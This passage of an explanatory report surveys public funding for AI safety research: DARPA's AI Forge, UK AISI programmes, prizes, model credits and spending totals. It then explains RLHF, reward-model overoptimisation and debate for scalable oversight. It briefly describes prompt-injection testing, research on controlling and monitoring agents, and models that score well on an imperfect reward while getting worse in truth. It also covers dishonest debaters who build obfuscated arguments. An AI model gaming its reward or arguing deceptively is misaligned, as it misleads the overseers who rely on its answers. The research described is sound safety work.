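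The main weakness of the design is the one-year limit. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes another US defence award, worth $7.5 million over five years, or also $1.5 million a year, for research that combines machine learning with logical reasoning. A five-year team can train doctoral students and recover from a failed first attempt, while an AI Forge team must have something to demonstrate after 12 months. The shorter limit makes sense for testing a sandbox against current agents, which companies may replace within the year, but it is a poor fit for mathematics that nobody knows how to do yet.

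The rules also exclude some good candidates. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, although other researchers can take part with approval. Staff of national laboratories can't participate. The limit of one proposal per university spreads opportunities widely, but a university with three strong teams must turn two away, even if both have better ideas than the winning teams elsewhere.

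Companies have a large role in AI Forge. They helped choose the challenges, and DARPA may share universities' responses to the request for information with company representatives who join the forum. DARPA tells AI companies that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. Their advice is valuable because their engineers know where current systems fail, but a company that helps design the tests for its own products has an interest in tests it can pass. GovSignals names the government sponsors but not the members of the Governing Council, so its account doesn't show whether companies vote on the awards.

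DARPA's request drew nearly 130 responses from universities. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In November GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* still showed no awards. It listed a new schedule as due on 23 October, which had already passed, so the page may have been out of date.

By then DARPA had revised the research agenda, as it had promised to do every six months. The second-cycle list has nine challenges in four areas. The added area, AI assurance, covers verifying difficult results from AI systems and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. A new challenge under AI control concerns AI systems that do research and development autonomously. The first list's separate challenges on poisoned training data and on systems that keep learning after deployment have no direct successors by name.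 Frequent revision keeps the programme close to current risks, but a rejected team that improves its proposal may find that the challenge is no longer on the list.

### Prizes

With a prize, researchers do the work at their own expense and the government pays only if someone succeeds. A US Senate bill, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act (S. 3336), would set up two prize competitions, with reported funding of $10 million. The bill was not yet law when Dorshow called for it after the Hugging Face break-in.

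A prize protects taxpayers from paying for failure by shifting that risk to the competitors. Suppose each competition offered a single prize of $5 million, and ten equally good teams entered. If one of them was certain to win, each team would average $500,000. If there was only a 50% chance that anyone would meet the target, the average would fall to $250,000, a sixth of AI Forge's first-cycle cap. A team that cared only about the money would spend no more than its average winnings.

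Some teams competing for a prize would spend more because they wanted publicity or planned to sell the result. These teams are likely to be companies, and a company that plans to sell a defence may have developed it without the prize. A university laboratory, though, has to pay its researchers before it knows whether it has won. The organisers could fund promising teams to compete, but the government would then take back some of the risk the prize was meant to remove.

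Ten teams competing for a prize may also repeat the same mistakes, since none gains by telling its rivals what failed. A grant fund can require recipients to publish their failures. A prize could include the same condition, but teams that expected to lose would have less reason to enter.

The organisers must also write down in advance what counts as success. This is fairly easy for a watermark detector. The organisers could collect watermarked and unwatermarked text, have people edit some of it, and measure how often each detector is wrong. For prompt injection, a fixed list of attacks would be a bad test, because teams could block everything on the list and nothing else. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, would be a much better test, but it would cost more because skilled attackers would need time with every entry.

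Alignment is the hardest of the four problems to turn into a competition. A model can pass every test the organisers think of and still have learned the wrong goal, like the agent in the coin experiment. A prize for the best score could then repeat the contractor's mistake in the benefits office, with researchers in place of the assistant. Prizes suit narrower parts of alignment better, such as finding a fault that the organisers have deliberately trained into a model.

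### Government laboratories

A government can also employ researchers directly. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. It tests models and does its own research, as well as giving out grants. Officials choose the questions for the in-house research, so they don't need to run a competition or negotiate a contract for each study.

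This arrangement suits work that needs repeating whenever a new model appears. For example, the AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A university team could do one such comparison, but a three-year grant gives it little reason to repeat it after publishing the first paper.

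In-house researchers also help a government spend the rest of its research money well. Someone who tests agents for a living can tell whether a proposed defence is new, which is difficult for an official without technical training.

The US counterpart, CAISSI, is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Through its role in AI Forge, it connects NIST's testing, such as the evaluations of agent hijacking, with university research.

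The name changes are a reminder that a government laboratory works for whoever is in power, though they don't show how much the research has changed. A new administration can redirect a laboratory more quickly than it can redirect sixty university grants. The connection to government can also be useful, because it can bring technical advice directly to the people making policy. In September 2026 the Burnham government made Jade Leung, who can now give such advice, both Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But an institute close to ministers may find it harder to publish results that embarrass them.

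AISI also needs companies to cooperate. It has expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding, which usually isn't legally binding. A developer unhappy with the institute's findings could offer less access next time. Unlike a larger budget, a law requiring access would reduce this dependence.

### Computing power and models instead of cash

Some safety experiments cost more in computing than in salaries. Suppose a researcher tests a defence against prompt injection on 1,000 tasks, with 100 attack attempts on each. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per attempt, the 100,000 runs would cost $50,000, more than the smallest TRAILS grant. Running the test on models from four companies would cost $200,000.

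A funder can provide computing power directly. In AI Forge's first cycle, teams estimated the computing power or model credits they needed. These had no fixed limit per project and did not count towards the $1.5 million cap, but teams had to justify their estimates. This arrangement removes a reason to choose a small, outdated model because it is cheap, but it also gives applicants a reason to ask for too much, so someone has to check the estimates.

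Companies sometimes supply the credits. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new UK programme on AI and biological threats, Eastern Eye reports. At face value, this is more than the £165 million the government is putting in, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Biological threats are outside the four problems, but the deal shows how hard credits are to value. If it costs a company 40p to provide a service it sells for £1, credits with a face value of £200 million cost it £80 million. The company gives up more if the credits replace purchases the laboratory would otherwise have made. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported in October that nobody had yet announced the terms.

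Those terms could determine what researchers can study. Credits usually let a researcher send text to a model and read the answer. Researchers can use this access to test whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, if the company permits such attacks, but interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, requires the weights. A company may also withdraw the model halfway through a project, leaving other researchers unable to repeat the experiment.

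Governments can avoid these restrictions by paying for open models. NSF is contributing $75 million, and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million, to an Allen Institute for AI project to build fully open models for US scientists. Researchers will be able to examine and retrain them without asking a company's permission. The project is for science in general, not specifically for safety research. The models may also be weaker than the best commercial ones. AISI's comparison suggests that even leading open-weight models are several months behind in hacking, and a fault that appears only in the most capable agents might not show up in an open model.

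Credits can reach a researcher quickly once a cloud service and an agreement exist, whereas building a data centre or training a new model takes much longer. But neither credits nor an open model will pay a doctoral student's salary, so for most projects such access supplements a grant. It is most valuable to people who already have a salary but can't afford to test their ideas on large models.

### Choosing an instrument

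Traditional federal procedures risk leaving US research on AI assurance and security permanently behind the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. The examples from AISI and DARPA suggest that a fast timetable isn't enough to prevent this. The Challenge Fund aims to decide in about two months, but the Alignment Project announced its awards about seven months after launching. AI Forge limits projects to one year, but it still had no active projects more than two months after its launch.

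The table compares the five instruments. A government can also combine them, for example by giving a university team a grant, credits to test its defence, and an AISI researcher to attack it.

| Instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | Speed | Problems it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants | Mainly the funders; a recipient paid in arrears can be left with costs if it misses a milestone | About two to seven months to an award, then often years of research | Open questions in alignment; the mathematics of privacy |
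| Managed forum | Mainly the government; universities pay for their own proposals and pitches | One year per project, after several rounds of selection | Control of agents and defence against attacks, where teams need industry's models and advice |
| Prizes | The competitors, unless the organisers pay them to take part | Depends on the deadline; a new prize may first need a law | Watermark detectors and defences against prompt injection, if the test is hard to game |
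| Government laboratories | The government | Slow to build, then quick to start new work | Repeated tests of new models; comparisons between developers |
| Computing power and model access | The provider loses the computing, and the researcher loses time | Quick with existing services, slow if someone must build the models or data centres | Large tests of agents; interpretability, if researchers get the weights |

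## How much is spent, and how priorities are set

No single figure exists for what governments spend on AI safety research. Most documented programmes run to tens of millions of pounds or dollars each, while the US government alone spends billions a year on AI research in general. The safety programmes cover different periods and kinds of work, so adding them up would give a misleading total.

### Why no single total exists

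US agencies sort their AI research into two categories, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). "Core AI" is research mainly about AI, and "AI crosscut" is research mainly about something else that also involves AI. Neither category separates safety research from the rest. The safety and security of AI systems is one of nine strategic priorities the council listed, and it marked 11 of 21 agencies and offices as working on that priority. A mark means only "some level of effort", so an agency with one small project gets the same mark as one with a hundred.

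One grant may also serve several purposes. If a university receives $1 million to build an agent that reads medical records and resists attempts to make it leak them, the project concerns privacy, prompt injection and healthcare. Counting the grant in full under each heading would bring the total to $3 million, while counting it only under its main purpose would record no spending on the other two.

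Similar labels can describe very different work. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two centres run by MITRE, a US non-profit. The centres will mostly develop AI tools for manufacturers and for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The infrastructure work uses AI for security, whereas research on prompt injection concerns the security of AI itself. But NIST also wants the centres to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. A count of safety spending could therefore include all or none of the $20 million, depending on how strictly it defines safety.

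Some defence spending is secret. The National Science and Technology Council reports only unclassified investment, and its progress report omits some classified activities. The armed forces have good reason to study attacks on AI agents, so the missing amount could be large, but outsiders can't estimate it from published budgets.

Finally, the same money can appear in several announcements. In the US, the president requests an amount, Congress appropriates an amount that may differ, and an agency then awards grants that researchers spend over several years. In the UK, UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) gives the fund's value as over £15 million, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives £27 million. The second figure includes the first, so the total is £27 million, not £42 million.

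### Counting grants one by one

One way to get a total is to read the grants and sort them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* did this for the National Science Foundation (NSF), using awards from the directorate that funds most of NSF's AI research. It covers awards from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 (October 2017 to September 2022).

The analysts searched NSF's database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". They chose broad terms to avoid missing anything, and found about 1,000 grants a year, many of which weren't really about AI. They then drew 100 grants at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and put each grant into one of seven categories: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, privacy, capabilities, applications of AI, and not about AI. Some grants also received a second or third category.

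The first four categories together made up "trustworthy AI", which received roughly 10–15% of the directorate's AI money each year, with no clear trend. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew from 0.1% to about 5% according to the summary of the analysis, or from under 1% to over 6% according to its detailed findings. The analysts couldn't explain the growth. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a second or third purpose raised the overall share to about 18%.

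NSF was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If the same shares applied to all of that spending, trustworthy AI received $80–120 million a year, including about $48 million for robustness and $16 million for interpretability. NSF's programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI accounted for only about $20 million a year, so a count based on programme names would have missed at least three-quarters of the funding for trustworthy AI.

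The yearly shares are rough because the samples were small. If 60 of a year's 100 sampled grants were about AI and all were the same size, 5% would be three grants, and one more would raise the share to almost 7%. The five-year averages are more reliable. The analysts also had to use their judgement to sort the grants, and the abstracts may leave out aims stated in the full applications.

These shares are out of date. The last awards were made two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when agents that read email and act on it weren't yet a common product. The categories also don't match the four problems. Robustness included deliberate attacks and failures in unfamiliar conditions, such as the agent that went to the coin's old location. Privacy covered much more than data extraction, and watermarking had no category.

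### What governments have committed

Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $1.25 billion for research, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that lawmakers directed NIST to spend at least $55 million of its funding on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million on expanding that work through its AI testing centre, now called CAISI. The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million.

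Both figures come from the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending bill. Section 4 of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a House-Senate conference committee. The bill became law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

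CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent it all on staff.

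Much of the centre's work lies outside the four problems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks such as testing whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, comparing US systems with those of rival countries, and opposing foreign regulations that the US considers burdensome. The centre also develops guidelines for making AI systems more secure, which is closer to prompt injection research.

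The table lists these amounts alongside the programmes described in the previous section.

| Country | Programme | Amount | Date or period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, with partners | Alignment Project | £27 million | July 2025 to February 2026 | Alignment | Awarded |
| UK | Extra money for AISI | £120 million | October 2026 | Testing and research on many AI risks | Pledged |
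| US | NIST's AI research and measurement | At least $55 million | Fiscal year 2026 | AI in general, including standards | Appropriated |
| US | CAISSI, probably within the NIST figure | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Testing, standards and AI security | Appropriated |
| US | CAISSI | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 | Testing, standards and AI security | Requested by the president |
| US | AI Forge | $40 million | From June 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness | Pledged; no awards listed by November 2026 |
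| US | TRAILS | $20 million | Small grants in August 2026 | Trustworthy AI | Awarded |
| US | Prizes in the Reliable AI Research Act | $10 million | No start date | Reliability of AI | Proposed |

Public bodies in Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, so any money they contributed to it is already included in the £27 million. The table omits their domestic programmes and has no entries for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India or China, so it can't be used as a world total or to show which country spends the most.

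Even the UK's £27 million fund is only partly public money. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which is about £5.6 million at $1.35 to the pound, or a fifth of the total. Philanthropic funders and other companies also support the fund, so the UK government's share is less than the remaining four-fifths.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISSI if it devoted the same share of its total budget to AI testing as the UK does. That is more than 50 times the centre's 2026 funding. The comparison is a useful sign of how much priority each government gives to testing, but a poor guide to how much the US needs, because testing a model costs roughly the same whatever the size of the national budget.

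The institute estimates that CAISSI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of what the White House has assigned to it, and $84 million to do all of it. The institute wants a larger centre, but it based these figures on a published list of tasks and salaries that others can check. Most of the money would pay for the centre's own staff. Contracts and grants would equal only 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, so a much larger CAISSI might still do little for university research.

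### Research budgets, philanthropy and companies

The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. NIST's $55 million for the following year is less than 2% of that, and only part of it is for safety. Safety researchers are competing for a share of a federal budget that is about a fifth of the $16 billion a national commission recommended in 2021 as the target for 2025.

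CSIS compares the $3.3 billion with the roughly $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024, but much of the private money pays for sales, products and data centres rather than research. A fair comparison would set public spending on safety research against private spending on it, which developers generally don't publish. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in its own alignment and safety research, but doesn't give a figure that could be compared with a government budget. Its documented $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project funds work outside the company, so it is little guide to what OpenAI spends internally.

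Philanthropic grants are easier to compare. In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to work on alignment, announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that the funder's chief executive called it their biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

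At the same exchange rate, the Alignment Project is worth about $36 million. The guaranteed part of Resolution's grant is about three times as large as this UK fund, which supports about 60 projects. Philanthropy was also faster. Resolution received confirmation six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, while the Alignment Project's awards took about seven months.

A large grant made quickly depends much more on one funder's judgement of one organisation. If Resolution's approach fails, so does the grant, whereas the Alignment Project could still produce useful results if several of its projects failed. Resolution hopes to use AI tools to make theoretical alignment research much faster, which is a reasonable approach but untested at this scale. It also pays well above university and non-profit salaries, so part of the grant may go towards hiring people whom public grants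 already support. It plans to pass on a small part of the money to outside researchers.

Large private grants change what public money is needed for. If philanthropists will fund a big alignment laboratory within weeks, a government may do more good by paying for work they neglect. Resolution's grant, for example, does not cover privacy or watermarking.

### How governments set priorities

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its *AI Action Plan*, under which DARPA was to set up a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with NSF and NIST's testing centre. The administration also wanted the next national strategy for AI research to prioritise these subjects. The plan led to a programme 11 months later, when DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge with the same three subjects as its research areas.

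Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* places a call for major investment in these subjects "at the heart" of the plan. That seems to overstate their importance. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy (text reproduced by CNAS, 2025). Safety research is one item among many, and $40 million for AI Forge is small beside a $3.3 billion research budget. The Institute for Progress notes that the plan's instructions to agencies are recommendations with no legal force. Agencies still need Congress to provide the money, or must take it from something else.

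The plan covers the four problems unevenly. It assigns DARPA research on interpretability, control and robustness, but not privacy. Interpretability and control are largely research on alignment, and robustness includes defence against prompt injection. The plan's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, also lists safeguards against deepfakes, which are relevant to detection.

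International agreements on priorities tend to be broader. The Singapore Consensus, first drawn up in 2025, divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Almost any project on the four problems fits one of these categories. This breadth probably helped people from different countries agree on the list, but it also makes the list less useful to an official who has $10 million to spend and must decide which of 50 good proposals to turn down.

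Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a paper in which the security company, RAND and others set out an agenda, drawing on more than 20 experts from AI companies, other industry, government and universities. The agenda includes public policy and coordination with industry as well as security engineering. As with AI Forge, the companies that advise on priorities have an interest in the result.

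### An attempt to rank the research

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research priorities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, led the work and later cited it in its advice to the US government on the national research strategy. The team divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 did, each rating only the areas they knew about.

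Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to give each area a score out of 25. They ranked 76 areas and left out the other 29, which had fewer than three ratings on either statement.

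| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 15 | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
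| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| 75 | Why training methods favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | How a model's errors vary with its weights | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Respondents generally preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. The preference is plausible, but many of the exact ranks depend on very few people. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area. Four rated defences against prompt injection, which would have moved from 51st to 44th if one of them had scored its tractability one point higher. The results for monitoring agents are firmer, because nine experts rated the area and largely agreed.

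The respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey may not represent the field. The team mainly invited people who had published on the listed areas, and the answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own subjects. About half of those who described their background worked in universities, and only one worked mainly for a government. The team advises treating the results as a rough direction rather than settled fact.

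The experts were asked about spending $10 million, which also affected the ranking because some research needs much more. They gave access control, which limits who and what can reach an AI system, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and it came 44th. A government with $100 million might reasonably choose it over an area near the top. For projects like this, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. AI Forge's $40 million, if spread evenly over its original 15 challenges, would provide less than $3 million for each, well below the $10 million the experts considered.

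### Comparing the ranking with the money

The next table sets the survey's results beside the documented public money for each problem.

| Problem | Position in the survey | Documented public money |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | From 3rd to 69th, depending on the method | The £27 million Alignment Project, partly private; part of AI Forge |
| Prompt injection | 51st, together with jailbreaks | No separate amount; part of AI Forge and of NIST's testing |
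| Data extraction | Unranked; all five privacy areas had too few ratings | No separate amount; about 5–6% of NSF's main AI awards in 2022 went to privacy of all kinds |
| Watermarking and detection | Unranked; too few ratings | No separate amount |

Alignment is the only area with a large fund of its own, and it includes some of the survey's highest-ranked topics, but the survey didn't necessarily lead to the fund. Within alignment, the gap between 3rd and 69th place matters more than whether a topic is labelled alignment. A funder who followed the survey would fund tests that catch deceptive models well before new ways to train models on AI feedback.

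Prompt injection is harder to judge. Its low rank reflects four people's opinions from early 2025, when fewer organisations let agents read their mail and act on it. Agent monitoring, which ranked fourth, could also catch an assistant that was about to send ten claimants' files to a stranger. A government could therefore accept the survey's results and still spend a good deal on protection against prompt injection.

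For data extraction and watermarking, a missing rank means only that too few experts answered. More answers might not have ranked them high, because the survey asked about disasters. Leaking one person's diagnosis or forging a single letter does far less than $10 billion of damage. Thousands of small frauds could add up to that amount, but a respondent thinking of one catastrophe might not count them. A ministry responsible for benefits or policing has good reason to give these everyday harms more weight than this survey did, and it would need to ask different experts a different question.

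## Alignment: training and supervising models

Much alignment research tries to repair or replace one standard method, which trains models on people's preferences. A model trained this way learns to satisfy an imperfect copy of human judgement.

### Learning from people's preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose the contractor for the benefits office wants the assistant to write better letters. First, the assistant drafts two letters about the same case and a caseworker picks the better one. Caseworkers repeat this for thousands of pairs.

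The contractor then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the caseworkers' choices. The reward model reads a letter and outputs a single number, its score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer letter A to letter B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until these probabilities fit the caseworkers' choices as closely as possible.

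Finally, the assistant writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and the contractor uses the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The reward model can score millions of letters, far more than any team of caseworkers could read. An alternative, best-of-n sampling, saves the compute of further training by leaving the assistant's weights unchanged. The assistant writes *n* letters about each case, and the office sends the one with the highest score.

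### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then picked answers using a smaller model's scores and checked the quality of those answers with the gold model.

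To measure how far the picking had moved the answers away from the original model's usual output, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on *n*:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here log is the natural logarithm, and the distance *d* is the square root of KL. The gold model's score followed a simple curve:

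R(d) = d(a − bd)

R is the gain in true quality over the original model's average answer. The constant *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes lower it. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At d = a/b, the gain is back to zero.

The next table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

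| Letters drafted per case (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, picking from 22,000 letters is barely better than picking from six. The contractor wouldn't notice, because the reward model's own score keeps rising.

The highest-scoring of six letters is probably good, but among 22,000 the reward model will badly overrate a few. If caseworkers tended to prefer warm letters, the highest-scoring letter may be the warmest, even though it promises a payment the claimant will never get.

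Random error can't explain the fall in quality. If each score were the true quality plus independent random noise, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, quality would still rise, on average, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues saw it decline, so the reward models must have made other kinds of mistake, such as errors that get worse as answers become more unusual.

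The researchers chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. Bigger reward models and more comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these experiments it did no more than stopping the training early would have.

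This 2022 work used GPT-3-era models, but later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, found that these methods have the same problem and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too.

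Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons gains nothing by allowing a large divergence and risks making the model worse.

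Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well. Because of the logarithm, that 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40% under the bare formula. The "human" choices again came from a large model, so the result still needs testing with people. If it holds, a grant that only buys more ratings of the same kind will bring diminishing returns.

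### Judging work the judge can't check

More ratings also don't help if the raters can't tell good work from bad. Suppose the assistant recommends rejecting a disability claim after reading 400 pages of medical records and case law, and a caseworker has ten minutes to rate the recommendation. She can judge whether it reads well, but not whether it is right. Training on her ratings would teach the assistant to write recommendations that sound right, even if they are wrong. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems on work people can't check "scalable oversight".

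Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an answer in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite conclusions, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is correct. Each model earns a reward for winning, so it has an incentive to find the other's mistakes. In the disability case, one model might defend the rejection and the other might reply that it relies on an out-of-date assessment. If the first insisted that the assessment was still valid, the second could point to a newer one on page 312, and the caseworker would then only have to read that page.

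According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide problems far too complex to solve alone if the debaters repeatedly break them into smaller ones. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge answers the small questions at the end correctly.

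A realistic but dishonest debater can exploit the first assumption by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate these "obfuscated arguments" with a debate over whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and a quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false. To win, the honest debater has to pick out a false one, which means finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Obfuscation also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

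Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in the other side's argument. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim, marks the estimator's probability as too high or too low, and splits that claim further. This continues until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction of the estimator's error right, and the reward depends on the size of that error. Irving, a coauthor, did his part at AISI, so public money paid for some of the work.

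In the prime number example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. That is enough to reject the argument, because all ten must be true for the number to be prime. The prover can't locate the factor either. If it picks a true claim, the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the tactic on that claim, the error shrinks to at most one point, and the reward shrinks with it.

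The guarantee requires an honest prover to have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when a few of its parts turn out to be slightly doubtful. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study gives at most a 20% chance of error in the conclusion. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step gives at most a 50% chance of error in the conclusion.

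An honest prover with a stable argument that it can fully support earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is now the number of rounds of splitting. If a prover answers correctly only half the time, a good estimator can limit its expected reward to half that amount plus a small error. This limit holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, but the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. True conclusions that have only unstable arguments lose, so the method gives up some correct answers for safety.

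This is far from a practical training method. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256, so training would have to detect a very small difference in reward. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of claims at each split. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

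AISI researchers also sketched a safety case based on debate in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises its assumptions: debate gives a trustworthy training signal, training settles on the behaviour the theory predicts, the models try enough different strategies during training, and obfuscated arguments don't win. The prover-estimator design addresses the last assumption, but the others have to be tested by experiment.

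### Debate with real judges

The best-known comparison is between debate and "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, and it can work less well as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in total. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, so the researchers could test whether debate corrected mistakes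 or created them.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
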